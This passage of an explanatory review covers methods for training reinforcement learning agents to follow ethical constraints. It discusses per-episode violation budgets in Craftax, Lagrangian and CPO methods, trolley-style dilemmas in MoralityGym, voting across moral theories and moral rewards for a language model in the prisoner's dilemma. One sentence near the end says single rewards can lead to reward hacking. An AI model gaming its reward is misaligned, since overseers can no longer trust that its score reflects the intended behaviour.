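These results are compatible with the linear embedding in the Public Civility Game, which only had to ensure that the highest-scoring policy was the right one. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because agents in complex worlds rarely find the best policy and designers need to know which of the others will score well.

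The difficulty is that the right action can depend on the past. Under a limit of one kill per episode, an agent standing next to a cow may kill it if it has killed nothing so far, but not if it has already killed a bat. If the state describes only the surroundings, the two situations look the same. Adding the number of kills to the state solves this, because the reward can then depend on that number.

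### Cows, wood and distant enemies

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley's *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, an August 2026 preprint still under review, compares methods that evaluate averages across episodes with one that evaluates each episode. They test agents in Craftax, a survival game where the agent gathers resources, makes better tools and fights enemies in newly generated worlds. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues designed the game to require exploration, long-term planning and memory, and found in *Craftax* (2024) that existing methods made little progress in it. The game runs so fast that Singh and colleagues could train each agent for a billion steps in about three hours on one graphics processor, which made 183 training runs practical.

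They defined three dilemmas, each with its own kind of violation:

| Dilemma | Temptation | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No Killing | Cows, bats and snails are easy food | Killing one of them |
| Sustainability | Wood is valuable | Each unit harvested beyond eight in an episode |
| Proportional Force | Hunting monsters clears the area | Killing a hostile creature that was more than five squares away |

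In No Killing, the agent can survive without breaking the rule by growing plants for food. An agent trained only on the game's own reward killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. In Sustainability, it harvested about five units too many per episode.

Craftax records each type of achievement, including killings, only once per episode, so an agent that kills six cows looks the same as one that kills a single cow. Singh and colleagues instead count each death by comparing the creatures before and after every step. Their count can still miss a killing if a new creature takes the dead one's place in memory within the same step.

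### Three methods that judge averages

The simplest method subtracts 10 points for every violation. Singh and colleagues tried three versions of it. One ends the episode at the first violation, another ends it at the fourth, and the third lets it continue.

They also trained agents on a weighted sum with ethical weights from 0.1 to 10, equivalent to penalties from 1 to 100 points. At a weight of 1, the agent receives the same reward as under the fixed penalty without early endings.

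The *Lagrangian method* is a common way of solving constrained optimisation problems. The designer sets a limit d on the average number of violations per episode, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty until the agent meets it. The agent receives the task reward minus λ (lambda) for each violation. After every update of the policy, the algorithm also updates λ:

λ ← λ + η (Ĉ − d)

Here Ĉ is the average number of violations in recently completed episodes and η (eta) is a small step size. The program also keeps λ between zero and a maximum. If the limit is 0.5, recent episodes averaged two violations and η is 0.1, the penalty λ rises by 0.15 points. It keeps rising while the average is above the limit and falls when the average is below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for breaking the limit.

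The designer no longer has to guess an ethical weight, but the adjustment can be unstable. According to *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), penalties and violations can keep oscillating, and the policies produced during training often break the limit. The limit also applies only to the average, as it did for the delivery robot that tossed a coin before each trip.

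### A budget for each episode

For the fourth method, Singh and colleagues wrote a utility function for a whole episode with task return R and v violations:

u(R, v) = σ(12 (k + 0.5 − v)) · R − ρv

Here k is the violation budget, and σ (sigma) is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. With the factor of 12, σ is almost exactly 1 while v is within the budget and almost exactly 0 once v exceeds it, so the points count in full until the agent exceeds the budget and then count for practically nothing. The agent also loses ρ (rho) points for each violation. Singh and colleagues set ρ to 10 for the strict version, which tolerates no violations, and to 1 for budgets of one, two and four.

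Reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, but this utility is known only at the end of an episode. The solution is to calculate the utility of the running totals after each step and reward the agent with the change. Suppose an agent with a budget of one has 20 points and then kills three creatures in a row, earning 2.5 points for each:

| Event | Points so far | Violations so far | Utility | Reward for the step |
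|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the killings | 20 | 0 | 20.0 | |
| First killing | 22.5 | 1 | 21.4 | 1.4 |
| Second killing | 25 | 2 | −1.9 | −23.4 |
| Third killing | 27.5 | 3 | −3.0 | −1.1 |

The rewards add up to the utility of the whole episode, because each step starts from the utility at which the previous one ended. The agent gains a little from the first killing but loses everything it has earned when it kills again. A fixed penalty would not have this effect, because it would subtract the same amount both times.

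To learn to stop after one killing, the agent must know how many creatures it has killed, so Singh and colleagues add the running totals to its observations. They train it with PPO, which the Ethical Gathering Game researchers extended to several agents.

The extra observations alone could be an advantage, so Singh and colleagues also gave them to agents trained on a weighted sum. These agents behaved much like ordinary weighted-sum agents. *AETDICE* (2026), which uses the same kind of step reward, explains why this is expected. With a linear utility, the running totals cancel out of the reward, so the best action doesn't depend on them.

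The running totals also have to continue after training. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out that an agent that acts on its accumulated rewards still needs rewards after it stops learning, unlike an ordinary agent. This is easy to arrange in a game, but a robot outside the laboratory would need working sensors for every kind of violation in its budget. If those sensors failed, the robot could keep committing violations after using up its budget.

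Replacing the sensors with a model that predicts violations may not be enough. If an action kills a creature half the time, the model will predict 0.5 killings, so the predictions won't show whether the agent has used up its budget. Vamplew and Foale recommend training the agent with predicted rewards from the start if the true rewards will be unavailable later, because the best policy may be different without them.

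### The same averages

The agents from all four methods fell on the same curve of average return against average violations. The agent without ethical training had a return of 37.1. The agents that almost never committed violations had returns between 30.9 and 31.9, so strict compliance lowered the return by 5.2 to 6.2 points, or about 16%.

Singh and colleagues expected the curves to coincide. Any point on the best possible curve of averages can be reached with some ethical weight, or by alternating between policies that are best at that weight. A method that judges episodes separately cannot improve on this curve. If it had seemed to, the researchers would have suspected that they had tuned the other methods badly.

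### The same return, different episodes

To look beyond the averages, Singh and colleagues compared agents with similar returns. They measured the share of episodes with more than one killing and the average number of killings in the worst tenth of episodes, a measure called *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). Each agent type played about 2,400 test episodes of No Killing.

| Agent in No Killing | Task return | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth |
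|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode utility, budget of one | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, ethical weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The per-episode agent exceeded its budget in about 10 episodes, the Lagrangian agent killed more than one creature in about 31, and the weighted-sum agent did so in about 330. The per-episode agent never killed three creatures in one episode.

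The large gap between the first and last rows is partly due to the choice of weighted-sum agent. Singh and colleagues consider the comparison generous to this agent, whose return is about a point higher, but on the shared curve a higher return goes with more killing. The reported shares imply that it killed about 0.9 creatures per episode, compared with roughly 0.5 for the other two, so it would have had more bad episodes even if its violations were spread in the same way. Another weighted-sum agent, with a return of 32.9, averaged only 1.18 killings in its worst tenth of episodes. An agent with a weight between theirs would have made a fairer comparison.

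The Lagrangian agent is a better match, and it is also a weighted-sum agent, with a weight tuned by the algorithm. It exceeded one killing in only 1.3% of episodes, although it was not given that limit. The per-episode utility reduced this to 0.4%. The difference in the worst tenth of episodes is statistically significant, but it is based on three training runs per method, and both agents kill far fewer creatures than the agent that kills ten in a single episode.

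It is also unclear which of these two agents harms creatures in fewer episodes. The per-episode agent kills at least one creature in 48% of episodes according to one table in the preprint, and in 56% according to another. The second table lists 48% for the Lagrangian agent, so the first may contain that agent's figure by mistake. The per-episode agent also has a slightly higher killing rate per step, which suggests the same error. If 56% is correct, the per-episode agent has fewer episodes with two killings than the Lagrangian agent but more with one, and it kills slightly more creatures overall.

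### Does a larger budget help?

Raising the budget from one to two and then four did not increase the return, which fell from 34.2 to 34.0 and then 33.2. The average number of violations in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and then 2.10. Singh and colleagues conclude that most of the temptation in No Killing lies in the first killing.

Another possible explanation is that the per-episode agent with a budget of four learned its own objective less well. It loses 1 point for each killing within the budget. A weighted-sum agent with a weight of 0.1 also loses 1 point per killing, and it rarely kills more than two creatures, so in practice the two agents are maximising almost the same thing. Yet the weighted-sum agent's return is 35.3, compared with 33.2 for the per-episode agent. Even after subtracting a point for each killing, the weighted-sum agent scores about 34.4, which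 is more than the per-episode agent's return before any penalty.

Discounting may be responsible, because the step rewards add up to the episode's utility only if later rewards count in full. Singh and colleagues trained most agents with a discount of 0.99, at which a reward 100 steps away counts for 37%. An agent that breaks its budget early has few points to lose at that moment, and discounting shrinks the later points it can no longer earn. Singh and colleagues also trained some agents without discounting, and found that discounting changed the return by as much as 3 or 4 points and lowered it by about 3 in No Killing.

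This makes it harder to accept that judging each episode separately does not reduce performance. With a budget of one, the per-episode agent scored 2.9 points lower than the agent without ethical training, and the Lagrangian agent scored 2.7 points lower. But the margins of error are 1.1 and 1.7 points, so three runs are too few to rule out a difference between the two agents of a point or more in either direction.

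### A plain penalty for a strict rule

For a designer who wants no killing at all, the simplest method is about as good as the strict per-episode one. With a fixed penalty of 10 points and no early endings, the agent killed in about 1% of episodes and had a return of 31.8. The strict per-episode agent killed even less often, but its return was 30.9. At the reported rates, the first agent killed about 18 creatures and the second about 5 in nearly 800,000 test steps.

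The plain penalty works because it is well above the roughly 2.5 points that a killing is worth. When an agent almost never commits violations, few can cluster in bad episodes, so it matters little whether the designer judges averages or individual episodes. The per-episode utility has an advantage only when the designer accepts some violations but wants to limit how many occur in one episode.

### Too much wood

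Sustainability is a more natural case for a budget, since a forest can recover from moderate harvesting. The per-episode agent with a budget of one violation and a return of about 34.5 exceeded that budget in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent with the nearest return. In the worst tenth of episodes, the per-episode agent averaged 1.14 violations and the Lagrangian agent averaged 3.73.

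The difference is much larger than in No Killing, but the comparison is less fair. More than one violation in 55% of episodes means an average of at least 1.1 violations per episode. Singh and colleagues used average limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, so this Lagrangian agent either broke its limit or stayed within a limit of 2 or 4, as the designers asked.

The per-episode agent's two figures are also hard to reconcile. If every training run had produced more than one violation in 10% of episodes, the worst tenth would average at least 2, not 1.14. The figures can both be right if they are averages over the three runs and most of the episodes with more than one violation come from a single run. Singh and colleagues report that one Sustainability run collapsed, but they don't identify the method, and they state elsewhere that every method trained without collapsing. Either way, 10% does not describe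 how a typical run behaves.

The agents also had little reason to use their budget. An extra unit of wood was worth about 1.1 points, but the utility function subtracted 1 point for it, leaving a gain of about 0.1. Measured by averages, one weighted-sum agent outperformed the others in this part of the curve.

### The dilemma that tempted nobody

The Proportional Force rule did not test any of the methods, because even the agent without ethical training killed a distant enemy only about once in 70,000 steps. The rule is also a poor measure of proportionality, because killing an archer six squares away is a violation even though the archer can be dangerous.

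The dilemma exposed a problem with learning a utility function from examples. Singh and colleagues trained a neural network as the utility function on pairs of episodes, which they labelled according to their own ethical rule. In No Killing and Sustainability, the examples included episodes with up to 11 and 26 violations respectively, and the network learned that more violations are worse. In Proportional Force, no example had more than one. The network then scored a 40-point episode at −21.9 with three violations and −26.2 with one, so it ranked the worse episode higher. Agents trained with this function lost about 1.5 points of return without becoming any safer.

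### Why an episode?

Singh and colleagues argue that violations should not average out, because good conduct in one episode does not bring back a creature killed in another. This is true, but it is not a reason to set a budget for each episode. Good conduct later in the same episode does not bring the creature back either, and the average counts all ten killings whether they happen in one episode or across ten.

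A better argument is that some harms grow faster than the number of violations. A herd might recover from losing one cow but not ten, and a user who suffers ten breaches of privacy in one session might be much worse off than ten users who suffer one each. The designer should then count violations over the period in which the harm accumulates, which may not be an episode. For a robot that runs continuously, a limit of one violation per day allows 365 in a year, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

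The strict version also has the odd result from the opening example. It subtracts 10 points per violation, so the agent that kills one creature in every episode scores about −10 on average, and the agent that kills ten in a single episode about 17.

### When the worst episodes can be controlled

Averages hide serious problems in other environments too. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested standard safe-learning algorithms on simulated robots with a budget of 25 safety violations per episode. On one navigation task, an algorithm averaged 19 violations, within the budget, but averaged 139 in its worst tenth of episodes. That result is much closer to the agent with the disastrous episode than anything in No Killing is.

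Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the worst tenth within the budget. In locomotion tasks, where a simulated body has to move without exceeding a speed limit, several methods succeeded without losing much return. One was the ordinary Lagrangian method with a lower average limit, although they did only one training run for that comparison. A lower limit might also have further reduced the Lagrangian agent's bad episodes in Craftax, probably with some loss of return, but Singh and colleagues did not try an average limit below 0.5.

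In navigation among many hazards, none of the methods worked. As the penalties became stronger, the return collapsed towards zero before the worst tenth of episodes came within the budget. One of the failed methods was based on *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), which keeps the remaining budget in the agent's state and replaces the task reward with a penalty once the budget is gone. Sauté RL was developed for limits that must hold in practically every episode, and the paper showed that one agent can learn to work with several budgets. Singh and colleagues leave a comparison with Sauté RL to future work. They also suggest training an agent directly on a limit for its worst episodes, an approach that *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) applies to robots.

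Tetteh and Fleming found that the worst episodes could be controlled only in tasks where agents could reliably produce episodes that were both safe and high-scoring. They treat this as a pattern in eight tasks, not a proven condition. No Killing fits the pattern well, since the strict agents kept about 84% of the unconstrained return with almost no killing. A per-episode budget may be much harder to keep in a game where the agent must kill to eat.

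## Conflicting moral demands in trolley-style tasks

An agent that must kill to eat cannot keep a rule against killing, so its designer must decide which breach is least bad. Philosophers study such choices with the *trolley problem*, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another version, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing somebody in front of it. Many people would pull the lever but refuse to push, although one death saves five in both cases.

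Most earlier test environments did not force the agent to choose between moral demands. The agent with the garbage could follow its norm, and the car had a route that avoided the pedestrians without making its passengers uncomfortable. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) turned trolley problems into a benchmark of 98 grid worlds in which the agent usually has to violate at least one norm.

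### Ranking the norms

In each grid world, a robot has to reach a goal square while trolleys roll along their tracks. It can move, wait, pull a lever next to it, or push a neighbouring person, animal or robot by one square. In the *PushOrSwitch* scenario, five people die if the robot does nothing and three die if it flips a switch. If it pushes a bystander onto the track, only the bystander dies.

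The designer ranks the relevant norms in a strict order, which Rosen and colleagues call a *morality chain*. Each norm has a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means full compliance. For a norm against personally harming anyone, the score is the share of episodes in which the robot harmed nobody by pushing. For a norm of minimising harm, it is 1 minus one-fifth of the average number of deaths.

The *morality metric* is a weighted average of these scores. The lowest-ranked norm has a weight of 1. To get each higher norm's weight, the benchmark adds 1 to the sum of the weights below it and divides the result by β, the smallest difference in a score that should matter. With β = 0.01, the higher of two norms has a weight of (1 + 1)/0.01 = 200, and a third norm above them would have a weight of (200 + 1 + 1)/0.01 = 20,200.

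If the robot flips the switch, it pushes nobody, so it scores 1 for personal harm. Three people die, so it scores 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 for minimising harm. If personal harm ranks first, the metric is (200 × 1 + 1 × 0.4)/201 = 0.997. The table shows the metric for all three choices under both rankings.

| Choice | Deaths | Metric, personal harm first | Metric, number of deaths first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
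| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The best choice depends on the ranking, which the designer must supply. The scores are also easy to misread. When the ranking puts personal harm first, saving two lives by flipping the switch raises the metric by only 0.002. When it puts the number of deaths first, even the best choice scores only 0.796, because somebody dies whatever the robot does.

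Rosen and colleagues used four rankings in their experiments. Two rank minimising the number of human victims above minimising animal victims, and animal victims above robot victims. The other two also rank avoiding personal harm to each group above minimising the number of victims in that group. One ranking of each type includes the robot's own safety. The longest ranking has seven norms, and the formula gives its top norm a weight of about 2.1 trillion. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking cannot represent tragic dilemmas, in which the conflicting norms have equal force.

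### Keeping the task apart from morality

The robot receives a task reward of 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 if it comes to harm, with a small penalty for every step. What happens to anyone else does not affect this reward. The environment separately reports events that matter morally, such as a push or a death. Another program applies the ranking to these events to calculate a *moral cost*, which researchers can use in training, and the metric, which covers 100 test episodes by default.

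This lets researchers change the ranking without changing the game. An agent can also do well at its task and badly on the metric, or the reverse. However, the program penalizes a forbidden act only once per episode. After pushing one person, the robot can push another without a further penalty under the norm against personal harm, although the additional death still counts towards total harm.

### Four trained agents and a random one

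Rosen and colleagues compared a random agent with four trained ones. The plain agent learned from the task reward alone, using PPO. The penalised agent also used PPO, but lost 50 points for each unit of moral cost. The Lagrangian agent adjusted the size of its penalty during training, as in Craftax.

The fourth agent used *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. Like the Lagrangian method, CPO limits the cost, but it applies the limit directly at each update instead of gradually adjusting a penalty. It first estimates how small changes to the policy would affect the return and the cost. These estimates are reliable only near the current policy, so CPO considers only policies within a surrounding *trust region*. It picks the one with the highest estimated return whose estimated cost is within the limit. If no policy in the region meets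 the limit, CPO ignores the task for that update and reduces the cost as fast as it can.

The results cover 14 combinations of scenario and ranking. This table shows the metric for four of them and the simple average of all 14.

| Scenario and top-ranked aim | Random | Plain | Lagrangian | CPO | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard switch, fewest humans harmed | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 |
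| *Switch7*, a larger switch puzzle, fewest humans harmed | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 |
| Standard push, no personal harm to humans | 0.508 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.764 | 0.889 |
| Push, switch or self-sacrifice, no personal harm to humans | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.447 | 0.227 | 0.255 | 0.739 | 0.909 |

The penalised agent did best in all 14 combinations. The plain agent did worse than random in 12, and the Lagrangian agent in 13.

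The plain agent fails because other people's deaths do not affect its reward, so it gains no reward by stopping at a lever on the way to the goal. Once it reaches the goal, it can no longer act. A random agent, by contrast, sometimes flips a lever by accident.

The Lagrangian agent's score matches the plain agent's to three decimal places in four combinations, so the two probably learned much the same behaviour. Rosen and colleagues conclude that existing safe-learning methods often fail in moral dilemmas. But they set the cost limit for both the Lagrangian agent and CPO to zero, which is impossible to meet when every choice harms somebody. CPO may have coped better because it reduces the cost when no policy within reach meets the limit.

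An impossible limit should also have kept raising the Lagrangian agent's penalty until it outweighed the task reward. The penalty may have risen too slowly, since it started at 0.001 and a million training steps allowed only about 61 updates. But the paper lists a penalty learning rate of 15, which would have taken it past 50 within a few updates, so either this figure is a misprint or the agent failed for some other reason. A fairer test would set the limit to the lowest cost achievable in each scenario.

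Like CPO, the penalised agent did well on the highest-ranked norms, but often at the expense of lower ones. The weights may explain this. If the program scales the moral cost to run from 0 to 1, as the benchmark allows, and personal harm ranks first in PushOrSwitch, the penalised agent loses about 50 points for pushing the bystander. It loses only 50 × 0.4/201 ≈ 0.1 points more for letting five people die than for letting three die. The paper gives the penalty for a single step as 1 point in one place and 0.1 in another. With either value, the agent would gain nothing by taking even one extra step to save two lives.

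The penalised agent also scores high because it learns with the same norms and weights that the metric uses, as the oracle does in the Jiminy Cricket games. Rosen and colleagues published moral scores but no task returns, so the effect of compliance on task performance is unknown. An agent that saved everyone it could but never reached its goal might still score well.

### Letting moral theories vote

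A strict ranking assumes that the designer knows which moral view is right. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, instead assign each moral theory a *credence*, the probability that it is correct. The designer could base the credences on personal belief or a survey. Their experiments use utilitarianism, which counts all harm equally, and a version of deontology that counts only harm the agent itself causes and treats pushing someone as worse than diverting a trolley.

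The simplest way to combine the theories is to multiply each one's rewards by its credence and add the results. But a theory that measures harm in thousands would then overwhelm one that measures it in single digits, and there is no agreed way to convert between their scales. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore look for a voting system in which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the scale of its rewards.

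One of their dilemmas offers three options. With five people on the main track, the rewards are:

| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push a man, who dies | −1 | −4 |
| Flip the switch, so that two die | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing, so that five die | −5 | 0 |

In *Nash voting*, each theory has its own learner, and every learner gets an equal budget of votes per episode to cast for or against any action. The program multiplies each learner's votes by its theory's credence and executes the action with the highest total. Each learner is trained to get the best result for its own theory, given how the other one votes.

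With only one decision to make, both learners have a reason to spend all their votes on their preferred option, so the theory with the higher credence determines the action. At a credence of 51% in utilitarianism the agent pushes the man, and at 49% it does nothing. It almost never flips the switch, although this is a tolerable compromise under both theories. In a simpler dilemma with one switch, the number of people on the track also has no effect on the agent's choice. The number does matter when each episode contains two dilemmas in a row, because the learners can then save votes for a more important decision.

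*Variance voting* prevents tactical voting by calculating the votes directly. For each theory, the program takes the expected return of every action, subtracts the average over all actions, and divides by the theory's typical spread (its standard deviation). It then multiplies the result by the credence in that theory.

If we treat the dilemma as a single choice, the average value under utilitarianism is −2.67, and the three options differ from it by +1.67, +0.67 and −2.33. For deontology, the differences are −2.33, +0.67 and +1.67. Both theories have the same spread, so dividing by it does not change the result. At equal credences, flipping the switch scores 0.67 above average and the other two options score 0.33 below. It remains the highest-scoring option when the credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%. In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, agents using variance voting also flipped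 the switch when the credences were fairly close.

### An option that nobody wants

Variance voting has a different weakness. Adding an option that does not win can change which of the others wins. Variance voting does meet the unanimity condition, so if every voter prefers one option to another, it does not choose the worse one. It is reasonable to want a voting system that always meets this condition and avoids the weakness, but according to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, the only such system that involves no chance is a dictatorship.

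Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrated this by adding a "doomsday" action to the simpler dilemma, where flipping the switch kills one person to save those on the main track. Doomsday has a reward of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so it is never the best action under either theory. Yet in many cases, adding it changed the agent's decision from flipping the switch to doing nothing.

This happens because the doomsday option makes utilitarianism's spread so large that dividing by it leaves only a tiny difference between one death and several. Suppose the number of people on the main track varies evenly from 1 to 10 and the credences are equal. If the dilemma is treated as a single choice, an agent without the doomsday option flips the switch to save seven or more people. With the option, it would flip the switch only to save more than 30 people, so it never does.

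Nash voting did not have this problem in the experiment. A designer could delete an action that every theory rejects, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to do this in more complicated cases.

Once the spreads have settled, variance voting is equivalent to a weighted sum in which each theory's weight is its credence divided by its spread. It therefore calculates the weights, so the designer does not have to choose them. Like other weighted sums, it would never choose a compromise such as the delivery robot's corner route. The designer still has to translate each theory into rewards. These experiments included no separate task, so they cannot measure how much the voting would reduce task return.

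### Reasons learned from corrections

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a 2025 master's thesis by Lisa Dargasz, tries to avoid choosing a moral theory. Its agent has to carry a parcel across a narrow bridge. People walk nearby and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent rescues them. If the agent collides with somebody on the bridge, it may knock that person into the water.

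The agent reasons with rules that each link a fact to a duty. A person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and a person on the bridge is a reason not to push. At each step, the agent checks which facts hold and which duties follow. If two duties conflict, it follows the higher-ranked one. If neither ranks higher, it chooses at random so that it can still act.

The duty not to push, a prohibition, activates a shield while the agent continues its delivery. The duty to rescue is a task, so it interrupts the delivery and switches the agent to a policy trained for rescues.

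The agent starts with no rules and learns them from a *moral judge*. If it walks past a drowning person, the judge says the agent should have attempted a rescue because somebody was in the water. The agent adds this rule and ranks it above the rules it was following at the time.

As written, this procedure can lead the agent to infer too much from an objection. If the agent needlessly knocks somebody off the bridge on its way to a rescue and the judge objects, the agent would rank "do not push" above "rescue", although the judge may want the rescue to come first when the agent cannot rescue someone without pushing.

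The thesis reports that the agent learned its duties from feedback and acted on them. It also compares the agent with one trained by ethical embedding and describes the results as promising, while noting limitations in the architecture and implementation. But the judge was a program with fixed rules, so the tests don't show how the agent would cope with people who contradict one another or change their minds.

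### The case against a single reward

The thesis objects to combining moral worth and instrumental worth (the worth of completing the task) in one reward. Its example reward for the bridge gives 1 point for delivering the parcel, −1 for pushing someone into the water and 1 for rescuing everybody, so delivering a parcel exactly offsets pushing someone in.

The reward values also determine how the agent resolves conflicts between duties, without anyone deciding which duty matters more. Suppose that hurrying over the bridge gives a 90% chance of a rescue and a 40% chance of pushing somebody in, while waiting gives a 40% chance of a rescue and no risk of a push. Hurrying has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and waiting has 0.4, so the agent hurries. If the chance of a push rises to 60%, the expected reward of hurrying falls to 0.3 and the agent waits, though the designer never chose the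 point at which it switches.

The thesis also objects that a reward for outcomes assumes that consequences alone make an act right or wrong, while philosophers disagree about whether every moral theory can be restated in terms of consequences. It raises a similar objection to Neufeld's supervisor, whose rules commit the designer to deontology.

Ethical embedding resolves the complaint about the parcel, since its weight is high enough that no delivery could make up for a push. The objection about conflicting duties is harder to answer, although it seems right that the agent's decision should depend on how likely it is to push somebody. An agent that always prioritised rescues would hurry even if a push were nearly certain and waiting would hardly lower the chance of a rescue. The thesis discusses its framework's neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem.

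### When is a learned policy moral?

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, by Aleks Knoks and Marija Slavkovik, asks what would justify calling a trained agent's behaviour moral. Metanormative theory is the branch of philosophy that studies what standards such as morality and self-interest have in common. The paper argues that a system needs a separate reward for morality, and that its most moral policy is the one that scores highest on that reward alone, without counting points for the task.

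The Pac-Man agent with the orchestrator fails this test because the reward it inferred from demonstrations combines a bonus for clearing the maze with penalties involving ghosts, so it measures neither morality alone nor success in the game alone. The ranked values in the driving task do better because separate rewards can represent different ways an act can be good.

But the paper objects to keeping the ranking the same in every situation. It uses the philosopher Peter Singer's example of someone who can either keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner or save a drowning child. The child's welfare clearly matters more here, but in another situation the promise might matter more than somebody's welfare. The paper also objects to treating achievement as a moral value, since completing one's own task is a matter of self-interest. If achievement ranks above any moral value, the agent will sometimes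 learn to act immorally.

A further objection is that a single total reward does not record moral reasons that were outweighed. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend to save a child still has a reason to apologise, because the promise still matters. The total also cannot show whether an agent responded to the right facts. Donating to a medical charity because most doctors have brown eyes would be the right act for a bad reason. A delivery robot that has learned to avoid certain squares without recognising the flowers in them has a similar defect.

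A defender of fixed values can accept the point about achievement and rank achievement last, as the designers of the driving experiment did. The ranking can also stay fixed while the definition of a violation depends on the situation. For example, the designer could specify that breaking a promise is not a violation when a life is at stake. This works only for exceptions the designer foresees.

The agent in the Public Civility Game arguably passes the paper's main test, since its optimal policy also scores highest on its separate ethical reward. But this won't satisfy anyone who expects the agent to give reasons, because it still can't explain why it put the garbage in the bin.

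The paper offers conceptual arguments and no experiments, so it does not show that agents built around reasons behave better. It concludes that, other things being equal, a method is more promising if people can describe it in these philosophical terms, but it does not treat this as decisive.

### Habits instead of rules

Ghasemi and Crowley worry more about changes in an agent's circumstances. Designers have to write rules in advance, so the rules can fail in ambiguous or unfamiliar situations. A shield may also make an agent obey without giving it good habits, as when Neufeld's Pac-Man, without its supervisor, went back to eating ghosts. Single rewards can make it hard to see how much of one moral aim the agent gives up for another, and they can lead to reward hacking.

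Ghasemi and Crowley want agents with virtues, which they see as stable dispositions to behave well. They suggest testing an agent by reversing its incentives or replacing its partners, then measuring how much of its good behaviour remains. To build such agents, they recommend learning from imperfect role models, keeping moral aims as separate objectives, and using *affinity-based reinforcement learning*.

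This last method starts with a *virtue prior*, a set of probabilities with which a virtuous agent would choose each action. The agent maximises

E[R] − λL

where E[R] is the expected return, L is the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and the prior, and λ determines how much that difference matters.

Suppose an official can act honestly or take a bribe worth 2 points, and the prior sets the probability of honesty at 90%. With λ = 10, the best policy is to act honestly 80% of the time. If the bribe doubles to 4 points and the agent continues to learn, the rate of honesty falls to 70%. The supposed disposition therefore changes with the incentives, and λ works much like an ethical weight. Raising λ makes the agent more honest, but only up to the 90% set by the prior.

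The evidence for this method is thin. Ghasemi and Crowley cite one earlier experiment, set in a role-playing environment inspired by *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border inspector. As λ increased, the agent chose the virtuous action more often, approaching the frequency in the prior. Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that the environment was highly simplified and had only one agent, and that the results were sensitive to λ and the prior.

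They also keep fixed rules in their own design. A filter first enforces non-negotiable constraints, then another component chooses between a virtue-oriented policy and one that aims for the best outcomes. A defender of fixed values can reasonably reply that this design still relies on rules where mistakes matter most. Explicit rules are also easier to correct, as the orange ghost example in Pac-Man showed.

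The complaint about hidden trade-offs applies less to ethical embedding than to a hand-tuned reward, because computing the convex hull shows the designer what the agent gains and loses at each weight before the rewards are combined. Ghasemi and Crowley themselves favour such multi-objective methods, and they leave open whether reinforcement learning can ultimately avoid reducing moral guidance to a single reward. They have not yet run their tests with reversed incentives or new partners, so it is unknown whether virtue-based agents would keep their good behaviour longer than agents trained with a penalty.

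## Moral rewards for language models in the prisoner's dilemma

Tests with new incentives or partners, like those Ghasemi and Crowley propose, are fairly easy to run on a language model, because a researcher can describe a new game in a few lines of text and the model can play it without further training. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model with moral rewards in one game and then tested it in others.

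They trained it on the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players choose at the same time, in each of a series of rounds, whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the points for one round, listing the agent's points first.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent earns 1 point more in a round by defecting, whatever the opponent does. But if both players defect they get 1 point each, and if both cooperate they get 3 each.

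### Four rewards for one move

Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards. The selfish reward is the agent's own points. The duty-based reward is −3 if the agent defects against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points. The fourth reward adds the duty penalty to the agent's own points.

Suppose the opponent cooperated in the last round and cooperates again:

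| Reward | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 4 |
| Duty-based | 0 | −3 |
| Utilitarian | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Selfish plus duty | 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

If the opponent defected in the last round, the penalty does not apply, and defecting earns a combined reward 1 point higher than cooperating. The best choice for a single round is therefore to copy the opponent's last move. Any penalty above 1 point would have this effect, so a penalty of 3 is more than enough.

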